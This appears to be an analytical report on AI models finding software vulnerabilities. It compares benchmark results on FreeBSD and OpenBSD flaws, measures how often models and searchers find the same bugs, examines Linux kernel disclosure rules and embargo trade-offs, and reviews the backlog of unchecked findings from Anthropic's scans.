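| Test | Code supplied | Other help | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
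| Semgrep, first test | One file | None | 2 of 40 attempts | 0 of 40 |
| Vidoc | One file, in parts | Access to other files | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Semgrep, second test | One function | None | 25 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| AISLE | One function | Source of the data, hint about wraparound | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

For Semgrep's tests, the FreeBSD column counts answers that made the flaw their main finding and explained how it worked. The OpenBSD column counts only answers that explained the flaw fully and concluded that the code was vulnerable.

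### The same two models with less code to search

The totals mix strong and weak models, so they are a poor guide to the effect of narrowing the search. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took part in both Semgrep's and Vidoc's tests, which allows a better comparison:

| Flaw and model | Whole file | File in parts | One function |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 |
| FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 |
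| OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 8 |
| OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 |

Both models went from rarely or never making the FreeBSD flaw their main finding to doing so every time. Models also agreed more as they detected the flaw more often. GPT-5.4 was the only one of Semgrep's five models to explain the flaw as its main finding when given the whole file. When given only the function, four of the five did so at least once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the flaw in general terms in all eight attempts.

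This would happen even if the models found flaws independently of each other. If two models each find any given flaw with probability *p*, the expected Jaccard index is about *p* / (2 − *p*), which is 0.05 at *p* = 0.1 and 0.82 at *p* = 0.9. Showing models the function that contains a flaw makes the flaw easier to find, and therefore makes the models look more alike.

Opus 4.6 did worse on the OpenBSD flaw when given one function than when given a file in parts. Vidoc's agents could look up related code elsewhere, which may have helped. The scoring also differed, as Vidoc accepted any answer that reached the same root cause, while Semgrep required answers to include three separate components. Opus 4.6 gave two of the three in its other seven attempts, and GPT-5.4 gave two in six of its eight.

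The component the models usually missed appears to be wraparound, judging by the abbreviations in Semgrep's results. Only 4 of the 40 single-function answers included it. Two of those came from DeepSeek R1, and one of the two still concluded that the code was safe. AISLE's message named wraparound, so its eight models were told the part that stronger models had most trouble finding themselves. Even so, only one of the eight explained the whole flaw.

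Semgrep's claim that its models needed extremely revealing hints fits the OpenBSD flaw much better than the FreeBSD one. Given only the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained how the flaw worked in all 16 attempts. Semgrep scored these answers as partial because they did not say how far the data could overflow, though a developer could have fixed the code without knowing that.

The whole-file test also provides good evidence that models specialise. Opus 4.6 mentioned the faulty FreeBSD function in seven of eight attempts, though never as its main finding, and the faulty OpenBSD function in none. Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the FreeBSD function in one of eight attempts and the OpenBSD function in all eight. Differences this consistent are unlikely to be chance. With only two flaws tested, though, it is unclear whether the models differ on whole types of flaw or just on these two functions.

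### Reporting a flaw after the fix

Agreement that a function is vulnerable means little if the models would also report a vulnerability in a safe one. After AISLE published its results, a reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested seven models on both versions, running most of them three times on each. The models reported the flaw in all 20 runs on the original code, but also reported a vulnerability in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run.

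The most common mistake, which several models made, was to argue that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative length. FreeBSD stores the length as a number that cannot be negative. A similar shared mistake may explain some of the seven unanimous findings that Echo filtered out.

False findings also limit what a company can gain by showing a model each function separately. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of which contain a flaw. A scanner that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce about 500 false findings. Isolating each function makes flaws easier to detect, but most of the work is then rejecting those 500 findings.

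### The model or the system around it

Fort divides security work into separate tasks, such as choosing code to examine, spotting a flaw, rejecting false findings and writing a fix. He concludes from AISLE's results that ability is "jagged", meaning that a model that is good at one task may be poor at another, and that a larger model is not always better. GPT-OSS-120b, for example, did best on the OpenBSD flaw but failed a simple test in which a short Java program only appeared to put a user's input into a database query. The smaller GPT-OSS-20b got the Java program right but missed the OpenBSD flaw. Fort therefore argues that a company's main advantage comes from the system that directs and checks the models. He expects cheap models that examine all the code to find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

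Some of this unevenness may be due to chance, since most models had only one attempt at the OpenBSD flaw and many had only one at the Java program. When AISLE repeated the Java test, OpenAI's o4-mini was right once in three attempts.

Semgrep replied that "discovery is orders of magnitude harder than verification". Recognising a flaw in one function is easier because somebody has already chosen the function and, for OpenBSD, the strange behaviour to think about. Fort acknowledges that AISLE's results are an upper limit on what the same models would do in a fully autonomous search, but he argues that a good harness would produce the same kind of narrow question by itself. The disagreement is about whether a harness can do this without knowing the answer in advance.

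AISLE then built a scanner to test this. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes how it has a cheap model write a briefing on each whole file, noting where outside data enters and which memory spaces have a fixed size. The model then looks for flaws using the briefing, and several rounds of review filter its findings. With this scanner, six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs. GPT-5.4 found it in all three of its runs, compared with two of eight when Semgrep gave it the same file with a plain request.

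The scanner also eliminated most of the false findings about the repaired code. GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly reported a flaw in the repaired function in all three of its earlier runs, but it reported that flaw in none of its three runs inside the scanner. Across all six models, only one of 18 runs still reported it. These figures are the best evidence for Fort's view, because the same models did much better inside a different system.

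These results do not show that the approach works on every flaw. AISLE had tuned the prompts for memory errors, and the FreeBSD flaw is a simple one. Fort does not report finding the OpenBSD flaw with the scanner. When AISLE tried the scanner on 15 OpenSSL flaws that its main system had found earlier, it reliably detected only a handful. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a rerun gave a different result.

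AISLE also ran the scanner on the roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings survived the scanner's own review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 that looked most promising and reported several real bugs, some of which the maintainers have confirmed. One was a memory error about 26 years old. When AISLE gave six models the file containing it, they found the error in 17 of 19 runs. Agreement was high partly because AISLE chose a flaw that a very small model had already found, so the other models were likely to be able to find it too.

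All three companies sell security products, and each recommended something like its own. AISLE and Vidoc concluded that buyers need a system around the model. Semgrep concluded that ordinary code analysis should first pick out the places for a model to examine. The figures in the tables do not depend on those recommendations, but how much help each company gave the models largely determined what it found.

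### Six flaws with the same limits for every model

A university test from May 2026 was stricter than AISLE's and broader than Semgrep's. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the files containing six flaws that Anthropic had linked to Mythos. Each model had three attempts to find each flaw, with tools for reading the code but no hints about what was wrong.

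GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1, and Kimi K2 in none. The FreeBSD flaw was the only intended flaw that two models found. GPT-5.5 also found one of the six flaws while working on another in the same file. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it gives appears to belong to Claude Opus 4 from May 2025, so its result may be weak evidence about newer Claude models.

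The models rarely finished without reporting a flaw. Together they submitted 53 findings, nearly all about suspicious code in the right file other than the flaw Claude Mythos found. They often settled on the wrong code early and spent the rest of the attempt on it. Some of the 53 findings may be real flaws, so a model that failed this test was not necessarily bad at finding them.

Neither this test nor any of the companies' tests included Mythos Preview, so nobody outside Anthropic knows how often it would find its own showcase flaws again under the same limits. If a model has a 5% chance of finding a flaw in each independent attempt, it will miss the flaw in all three attempts 86% of the time, but will almost certainly find it at least once in 100 attempts. David and Gervais similarly say that public evidence doesn't show how much of Mythos's success came from its ability and how much from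 the size of Anthropic's search.

Other evidence does suggest that Mythos Preview was better than its rivals at finding flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* cites a test by the security company XBOW in which Mythos Preview clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 at finding flaws in websites when both models could only read the code. The author thinks AISLE's results are no reason to doubt this, but also thinks GPT-5.5 was better value for most security work.

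The showcase flaws are also an unusual sample. Anthropic presumably chose them because they were impressive, and Vidoc Security points out that more than 99% of what Mythos had found was still secret. Other models may match its ordinary findings more often than its most famous ones.

Mythos has missed flaws too, some of which another system later found. AISLE reports finding three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its work there. In a forum reply, Fort adds that AISLE's system found six flaws in curl, each with its own CVE, after a Mythos scan had found one of low severity. AISLE's system had the advantage of coming second, and these results compare whole systems rather than models.

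### Models released since April

The failures of April 2026 are out of date. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6, Z.ai has released GLM-5.3, and Anthropic has followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Mythos 5 improved only modestly on security benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, so much of the change since April has been other models catching up.

Newer open-weight models can find at least some of the showcase flaws. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a harness that has a model write down the rules a program should obey and then looks for ways to break them. Using DeepSeek V4 Pro, the harness took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a wolfSSL flaw that Mythos had reported first. This is a single success on a flaw the researchers already knew about, and they did not test the same model in a simpler harness for comparison.

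### Known flaws in other kinds of code

Two academic studies tested older models on larger collections of known flaws. *QuiLL* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, posted in 2025 and revised in 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4 and several small open-weight models, on short pieces of code from four projects. The code covered 15 CVEs in both vulnerable and repaired versions. The models largely succeeded on the same CVEs. Nearly all recognised and correctly explained three flaws, and none correctly explained at least three others.

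Safdar and colleagues suggest that the models' training data is too similar. Another explanation is that some flaws are easier to see in a short piece of code, which would lead even models with very different training to find the same ones. The researchers had also removed the need to search the project, as in HoF-Bench.

Yes-or-no scoring can exaggerate how far models agree, as one example from the study shows. With one prompt, three of four models correctly called a piece of video software vulnerable. Two of them identified the flaw, which is that the program uses numbers from a video file without checking their range. The third, LLaMA-3-8B, cited general memory problems and unrelated code. A yes-or-no score would count all three as agreeing, although only two had found the flaw. Over the whole study, no model gave both the right answer and the right reason in more than 33% of its tests.

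Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis (2026), in *Large language models for vulnerability detection*, found that none of 11 models led on every kind of code. Only two of the models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3, worked on all four of the study's collections. The table gives the share of samples for which each model named the right type of flaw:

| Code | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Android, short extracts | 23.0% | 21.7% |
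| Android, longer samples | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) | 55.7% | 85.6% |
| Software for connected devices | 24.0% | 17.4% |

Llama 3.3 was far ahead on smart contracts and somewhat behind on connected devices. When the models only had to say whether the code had any flaw, Llama 3.3 led or tied on all four collections. That test was too easy to be useful on the 100 longer Android samples, all of which were vulnerable. Both models called every sample vulnerable but named the right type of flaw for only 57.

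The other nine models, all older, examined only those 100 Android samples, which cover ten categories of flaw with ten samples each. GPT-4 found every sample of badly handled passwords and keys but only half of those with insecure communication. Four smaller models found all ten samples of insecure communication, yet three of the four found none of the password and key flaws. Ten samples are too few to rank two models with similar scores, but a difference between ten and none is unlikely to be chance. Kouliaridis and colleagues recommend choosing a model to suit the kind of code it will examine.

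## Whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws

Echo warns that a defender who uses one model may never see the flaw that an attacker finds with another. In 2026, however, the maintainers of the Linux kernel complained that many people were reporting the same AI-found bugs. Both can be true, because two searchers may rarely find the same flaw, but when ten people search the same code, they find most of its easier flaws more than once.

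### One attacker and one defender

Echo's counts allow a rough test of its warning. The average model listed about 48 findings, and two models' lists shared about 8 on average. If an attacker runs one of these models once and a defender runs another, the defender would miss about 40 of the attacker's 48 findings, or 84%.

The data don't support "never", because a second run might find some of the missing flaws. Some of the 40 would also be useless to an attacker, since Echo's tests confirmed only 42 of the 121 findings.

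Attackers can get GLM-5.3 much more easily than Mythos 5.1, so a defender who relies on Mythos 5.1 should worry most about the flaws that only GLM-5.3 reported. The defender can find some of these flaws cheaply by also running GLM-5.3, since Echo's runs of that model cost about $22.

### Duplicate reports about the Linux kernel

Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle the kernel's security reports, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the kernel's private security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That later rose to perhaps ten a week, with the extra reports mostly worthless AI output. Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten a day, and most were correct. Every day the team also saw two people report the same bug after using the same or slightly different tools, which Tarreau said "never happened before".

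Willison posted the comment on 3 April, four days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so most of these duplicates probably came from models that anyone could use.

In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, wrote that AI reports had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable, with enormous duplication", according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). He blamed researchers who ran the same tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*.

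Neither Torvalds nor Tarreau gives a count of duplicates, but Tarreau's figures suggest that chance alone can't explain them. Eight reports in a day make 28 pairs. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that Linux 7.2 had more than 1,500 CVEs, up from about 500 per release before Linux 7.0. If each report described a random one of 1,500 flaws, two reports from the same day would match about once every eight weeks, but the kernel's security team says that matching reports often arrive on the same day.

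Something must be leading people to the same code at the same time. The cause might be a new model, or the announcement of one flaw might prompt many people to ask their models to look for similar ones.

VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts*, by contrast, counted only 2 findings marked as duplicates among the 2,736 in Anthropic's disclosure ledger five months after Project Glasswing launched. Anthropic spread its reports over hundreds of projects and used a model that few others had, so it should have found the same flaws as other researchers less often. But that count is probably too low, given the repeats that Anthropic itself found in November.

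### Three searchers and ten

The simple model that gave 288 flaws for Echo's projects, with each search finding any given flaw with probability 1/6, also shows how duplicates grow. The share of the discovered flaws that at least two of *n* searchers find is:

1 − *n* × (1/6) × (5/6)^(*n* − 1) / (1 − (5/6)^*n*)

| Searchers | Reports they send | Different flaws | Flaws found more than once | Reports that repeat another |
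|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 144 | 121 | 18% | 16% |
| 10 | 480 | 241 | 61% | 50% |
| 30 | 1,440 | 287 | 97% | 80% |

With ten searchers, half of the reports are repeats, although any two searchers still share only 8 of their 48 flaws.

A company that scans alone still misses five-sixths of the flaws any attacker finds, unless somebody shares the results of the other nine searches. A maintainer who receives all ten lists would already know about 40 of the 48 flaws an attacker would find in an eleventh search. Duplicate reports waste a maintainer's time, but they are also a sign that few of the flaws these searches can find remain unreported.

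That holds only for flaws that are fairly easy to find. If each of ten searchers has a 1% chance of finding any given hard flaw, about 4% of the hard flaws they find will be on more than one list. Attackers can expect to keep such flaws to themselves the longest.

People who use the same model and prompts find the same flaws much more often than independent searchers do. On Conduit, the AI gateway that Galea Curmi and Wilde scanned, two runs of one model usually had a Jaccard index between 0.41 and 0.62. For lists of equal length, an index of *J* means that each list contains 2*J* / (1 + *J*) of the other, which gives 58% to 77%. The simple model of independent searchers gives 17%, but for different code, so the figures are only roughly comparable. An attacker who wants flaws that nobody else has found would do better with an unusual model or harness than with a popular tool and its default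 prompt.

Repeated searching should also leave fewer flaws to find. In November Torvalds passed on a claim that fixes were arriving faster than new reports in eBPF, the part of the Linux kernel that runs small programs inside it. He thought most other parts were not there yet, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Fixes can also overtake reports because developers work faster, so this is weak evidence that the easy flaws are running out.

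### Rediscovery before language models

Researchers tried to measure rediscovery long before AI models could search code well, mainly because governments keep some flaws secret to use for spying. If other people soon find the same flaws, that secrecy leaves a government's own citizens exposed to attack.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, including flaws in Chrome, Firefox and Android. They estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are discovered independently by at least two parties within a year. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1% to 9%.

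The same year, Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of more than 200 exploits for flaws that the exploits' owners had kept secret. Within a year, outsiders discovered and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile. The exploits and their underlying flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before public disclosure.

The two studies looked at different flaws. Herr and colleagues counted bugs that people were hunting and reporting in popular software. RAND studied flaws found by specialists who had reason to prefer ones that others would miss. RAND could also see only public rediscoveries, so it would not have counted a second attacker who quietly found the same flaw.

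Rediscoveries in the Android data follow a similar timing to what the kernel team experienced. Others rediscovered 13.9% of the flaws within 60 days and 20% within 90, but only slightly more than 21% within 120. Rediscoveries therefore came in clusters even before language models. AI seems to have made the clusters larger and shortened the gap between discoveries from weeks to hours, though nobody has repeated the 2017 measurements on 2026 flaws.

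### What happened when large companies got Mythos

Attackers don't report the flaws they find, so duplicate reports leave those flaws out. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) looked for evidence about attackers by examining what happened after Project Glasswing gave large companies a better model than attackers had.

The study compares 13 Glasswing companies, which got access to Mythos Preview and include Microsoft, Google and Apple, with 267 Chinese companies that Anthropic's terms exclude. It counts the vulnerabilities published in each company's products from October 2025 to September 2026, and measures how much more the count grew at the Glasswing companies than at the Chinese ones. This removes the effects of permanent differences between companies and of changes that affect both groups equally.

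Chinese companies disclose flaws under different laws, which require them, for example, to report flaws to a ministry within two days. Mosk found no sign that these rules or their effects had changed around April 2026, and he found no effect when he tested a pretend launch date one year earlier. As a second check, he compared the Glasswing companies with 26 large non-Chinese ones, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. This comparison stops in May 2026, because some of the 26 may have received Mythos in June.

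Mosk dates attacks from two catalogues of exploited flaws, one from the US government's cybersecurity agency and one from VulnCheck. The percentages and ranges here follow from his published estimates:

| Measure at the Glasswing companies | Compared with | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | Chinese companies | +119% | +46% to +228% |
| High-impact vulnerabilities disclosed | Chinese companies | +151% | +66% to +278% |
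| Vulnerabilities disclosed, to May | Large non-Chinese companies | +40% | −5% to +107% |
| Number exploited within one month | Large non-Chinese companies | +11% | −54% to +164% |
| Number exploited within three months | Large non-Chinese companies | −34% | −68% to +38% |

Monthly disclosures at the average Glasswing company rose by about 36 relative to the Chinese companies, more than doubling. Flaws that need an understanding of what the program should do, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as memory errors, which models find most easily.

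Mythos may not have caused all of this increase. Claude Opus 4.6, which Chinese companies also could not use, came out in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change starting that month, the increase he attributed to Mythos fell to about 63%.

Disclosures rose, but the number of exploited flaws did not change detectably. As a result, the share of the Glasswing companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell relative to the Chinese companies' share, by about two-thirds of its earlier level of 1.4%. Mosk calls this decline suggestive because the treated group had only 13 companies.

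He says the counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. The three-month range supports this, but the one-month range includes a doubling. The counts also cover only flaws published up to May, before most of the increase. Microsoft, for instance, disclosed an average of 178 flaws a month in April and May and 592 a month from June to September.

The result could mean that defenders removed flaws that attackers would soon have found, or flaws that attackers would never have used. The search would be far more valuable in the first case, but Mosk's data can't yet distinguish between the two.

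A fall in zero-days, which are flaws exploited before they become public, would favour the first explanation. If defenders had found the attackers' flaws first, there should be fewer zero-days. The number did not change significantly. But the Glasswing companies have only about four a month, and attackers had probably prepared most of the 2026 ones before the launch, so an effect could take longer to appear.

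The study also has evidence on the overlap between flaws that companies find themselves and flaws that outsiders report. The number found by a Glasswing company's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. Reports from outsiders, who did not have Mythos, also rose, from about 18 a month to 54, mostly because of people with no credited finds in 2024. So even with the best model, these companies did not find every flaw before people with weaker models did.

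Outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers who had never worked on it, and more flaws elsewhere. The companies' staff may have been finding the same flaws first, though these outside researchers' finds had already been gradually declining in 2025.

### The Linux 7.4 rules

The Linux kernel's developers have decided to assume that others will find the same flaws. Under an older version of the kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, reporters sent security bugs privately unless the bugs were already public or trivial to discover, for example with a scanning tool anybody could run. Tarreau then proposed new rules based on the security team's discussions, and the documentation's maintainer accepted the rules on 12 May (Tarreau, *Documentation* thread, 2026).

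By September, the Linux kernel documentation had added AI tools to the exceptions. Anyone who found a bug with AI help "must treat it as public", even if they had good reason to think nobody else knew about it. The stated reason was that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day".

The September text was inconsistent about what to publish. One passage assumed that the whole report would go to a public list, while another sent only the fix there. Tarreau's rewrite, which Torvalds merged in November for Linux 7.4, settles this, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*. For a bug found with AI help, the reporter now:

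1. posts the fix and a description of it publicly, without explaining how to exploit the bug
2. sends the full report privately to the maintainers, with a pointer to the public fix
3. includes in that private report a reproducer, the kernel's term for a proof of concept

The rewritten guide says that keeping such a bug private "would protect nobody" and promises that reporters who follow the procedure will never be blamed for it.

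Public fixes also get better testing. Several teams of kernel developers run automatic tests on fixes posted to the lists, and an automated reviewer called Sashiko checks them too. A fix sent privately misses these checks and still has to go to the lists afterwards, as Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*.

The kernel's developers no longer delay finished fixes for AI-found bugs. This is a smaller change than it would be for most software, because they already preferred to release fixes at once and would delay a finished one for at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

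The main risk is that a skilled attacker can often work out a flaw from its fix. Leaving the exploit out of the description slows attackers down, but probably by less now that models can also read the fix. The rule depends on how the reporter found the flaw, not on how easy it is to find, so it also covers hard flaws that other people are unlikely to have found.

Publishing a reproducer is more dangerous than publishing a fix. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* that six Linux flaws became public in October. Developers had not yet merged a fix for one of them when it became public with a working exploit that gave full control of the machine. The kernel's ban on public reproducers is meant to prevent this kind of exposure.

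### When secrecy helps

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date. Whether it protects users depends on how likely attackers are to already know about the flaw.

Some developers now assume that attackers and defenders find the same flaws. On a public security mailing list in April, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that any model will give a similar result to another person who asks a similar question, so people should treat AI-found flaws as already known. In the same discussion, Tarreau (2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*) replied that embargoes "now play against security" because users stay exposed while developers wait. He added that a determined attacker could run a small model several times instead of using a strong one.

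Echo's results contradict Bachmeyer's premise, at least when different models each run once. Tarreau's argument doesn't depend on that premise. If each run has a 1/6 chance of finding a flaw and the runs are independent, ten runs have an 84% chance of finding it at least once.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a fix is ready. If developers publish it now, attackers can study it, and users are exposed for the *D* days it takes them to install it. If developers first wait *T* days so that companies can prepare, users install it faster, in *E* days. But an attacker who already knows about the flaw, which has probability *q*, can use it during the wait as well. The expected exposure is then *qT* + *E* days, so waiting helps only if:

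*q* < (*D* − *E*) / *T*

For example, if a 7-day embargo cuts installation time from 10 days to 8, it helps when *q* is below 2/7, or 29%. The embargo is therefore worthwhile with one attacker who has searched once, when *q* is 1/6, or 17%, but harmful with three such attackers, when *q* is 42%.

Only attackers count towards *q*. If ten other people have searched the code, the chance that at least one of them knows about the flaw is 84%. But if nine of the ten would report it and only one would attack, *q* is 17%. Duplicate reports show that others can find the flaw, but nobody has measured how many of those others are hostile. The reports therefore don't prove that an embargo is useless.

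The low overlap that Echo reports favours embargoes, because an attacker probably doesn't know about a flaw that a defender has just found. But it also means that the attacker may have found flaws that the defender hasn't, and an embargo does nothing about those. For those, the defender needs more searches with other models, or protections that limit the damage from an unknown flaw.

The high overlap seen in the kernel is a reason to act quickly. It makes a defender's own search more useful, since the flaws it finds are more likely to be ones that attackers would use. But users benefit only once they have installed the fix. Mosk found that Linux distributions, the organisations that package the system for users, typically shipped fixes for the Glasswing companies' flaws within a day of publication. He could not observe when users installed them.

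Under both the disclosure convention in Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* and the kernel's rules, the fix normally comes out before the details of the flaw. The main difference is that Anthropic keeps work on the fix private, while the kernel's reporters propose and test their fixes in public.

A project can use different rules for different flaws. If a second person reports the same flaw during an embargo, the maintainers have direct evidence that others can find it, and a good reason to release the fix at once.

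## The work of checking and fixing what models report

A flaw stays dangerous until someone confirms it, writes a fix and releases that fix. Models have sped up the search for flaws far more than these later steps. Anthropic's scanning of open-source software is the largest documented case. The company publishes how many findings get through each stage. By 22 May 2026, its models had produced 23,019 findings, and maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws.

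### Anthropic's scans from May to November

By that date Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its dashboard counted reports to 281 of them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the rest of the May counts, and the dashboard gives those for Anthropic's latest update:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates (findings before any outside check) | 23,019 | 37,966 |
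| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the total at over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By early November the list had grown by 8,000 or 9,000, but people had reviewed only a few hundred more.

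Between May and November, the models reported about 91 candidates a day and the outside firms reviewed about 27 a day. At that pace, the firms would need more than three years to review the 31,590 unreviewed candidates, even if the models found nothing new.

Anthropic also sends findings straight to maintainers without an independent check by an outside firm, sometimes because the maintainers ask for them. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) had gone out this way.

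The other 1,862 reports covered less than a third of the 6,009 flaws the firms had confirmed. Some of the remaining 4,147 are bugs that somebody else had already reported or that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. But Anthropic writes that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Faster checking alone would therefore still leave confirmed flaws waiting to be reported.

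Known fixes rose from 6% of reported flaws in May to 12% in November. Anthropic said in May that the number was low because many reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who write fixes were already overloaded. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) describes "something fishy about the data" and criticizes Anthropic for not releasing details. Anthropic does publish the details of a flaw once its disclosure window closes, so outsiders can check some of the findings, but not those still awaiting disclosure.

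### Real flaws and severe flaws

The 90.8% is the share of reviewed findings that were real flaws of any severity. Echo's 56% is the share of High and Critical ratings that held up after an attempt to exploit the flaw. The two figures don't conflict, because a flaw can be real but minor.

Anthropic also defines a real flaw more broadly. Its count includes bugs outside a project's threat model, which describes the attackers and inputs the project defends against. Node.js, for instance, treats data from the network as untrusted but trusts the operating system it runs on. Echo removed documented behaviour before counting, so it would have dropped some findings that Anthropic's reviewers accept.

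The reviewed findings were not a random sample either, as Echo pointed out to Help Net Security's readers. By Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview had rated about 27% of all candidates High or Critical, but these made up roughly 92% of the findings that reviewers had examined by May. The 90.8% is therefore weak evidence about the Medium and Low findings that fill most of the backlog. Even if only half of the candidates still unreviewed in November were real, they would include more than 15,000 flaws.

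Severity ratings fared worse than validity. By May, 27 of the published flaws had CVEs, and Help Net Security compared Mythos Preview's ratings with those from maintainers and independent scorers:

| Rating | Mythos Preview | Maintainers and independent scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 of the 27 flaws, and the model's rating was too high for 13 of those. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs long multi-step jobs for other programs, as Critical because an attacker could control other users' jobs. Temporal's maintainers rated the flaw Low because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. The model also rated a flaw in the storage software MinIO as Critical, while an outside firm rated it High and the maintainers settled on Medium. That attack requires the main administrator's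 token and only lets the attacker read data.

A model that sees only source code can't easily tell who holds such credentials in practice. Maintainers who handled reports in the order of the model's ratings would have started with several flaws that could wait.

### Why another model adds work

In Echo's test, using more models meant many more findings to check, because the models mostly reported different flaws. The average model listed about 48 findings, and a second model would have added about 40 new ones. All three together produced 121, or two and a half times as many as one model. Merging duplicates reduces the work only slightly, since it removes about 22 of the original 143 reports.

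Two runs of the same model overlap more. On Conduit, they typically shared about two-thirds of their findings, so a second list of 48 would add only about 16 new findings to check.

Somebody also has to check the reports for duplicates, even if few turn up. A set of 143 reports contains 10,153 possible pairs. Software can quickly rule out most of them, for example when the two reports concern unrelated parts of the program, but the rest need closer comparison.

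Checking the findings can easily cost more than the search. Echo's searches cost about $355. Assuming a specialist charges $100 an hour and spends an hour on each of the 121 findings, checking them would cost $12,100, or 34 times as much. Adding GLM-5.3 to a search costs only about $22, but checking 40 new findings would cost another $4,000. Even at five minutes per finding, checking the 121 findings would cost about $1,000.

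High overlap between models' findings leads to duplicate reports. When several people report the same Linux bug, the maintainers have to read every report but need only one fix, whereas each real flaw needs its own fix when the models find different ones.

Echo surveyed more than 80 senior US security leaders in July 2026. Of these, 37% said their biggest barrier to securing their software supply chain was finding more vulnerabilities than they could fix, and only 11% planned to spend next on more detection. Echo has a commercial interest in this result, but it is consistent with the backlog in Anthropic's counts.

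### How people and models check a finding

In Anthropic's May account, a reviewer takes four steps:

1. reproduces the flaw
2. rates its severity again
3. checks whether a fix already exists
4. writes a detailed report for the maintainers

Six outside firms do most of this work. Their combined pace of 27 findings a day comes to four or five per firm.

Software can do much of the first step for memory errors, so Anthropic focused on those in its earlier searches. It then had Claude criticise the remaining reports, merge duplicates and reprioritise the list before people checked each report.

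The company's product for scanning a customer's own code relies more on the model for checking. According to Anthropic, Claude tries to prove or disprove each of its findings and gives each one severity and confidence ratings. A person must approve any fix.

A model that checks findings can repeat the mistake that produced them. In Snyk's test, all 25 runs reported an attack on a database that didn't exist. If any of those models had been used to check that finding, it would probably have repeated the error.

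The judge can also reject real flaws, as the models did on Conduit. These errors are easy to overlook because nobody normally reads the rejected reports, and they don't lower the validity rate, which covers only the findings the judge accepts. A stricter judge can therefore make a scanner look more accurate while the scanner misses more flaws.

Using a different model as the judge, as Cloudflare does, is risky when models overlap so little in the flaws they find, because a model that would have missed a flaw in its own search may also fail to recognise it in another model's report.

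### OSS Scanner

On 8 October Anthropic launched a free service that sends reports to projects that opt in, without human review first. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* calls it an "optional fast track". The reports come directly from the company's strongest models and include steps to reproduce each flaw and sometimes a proposed fix. Later scans look for new flaws and for ones that earlier scans missed.

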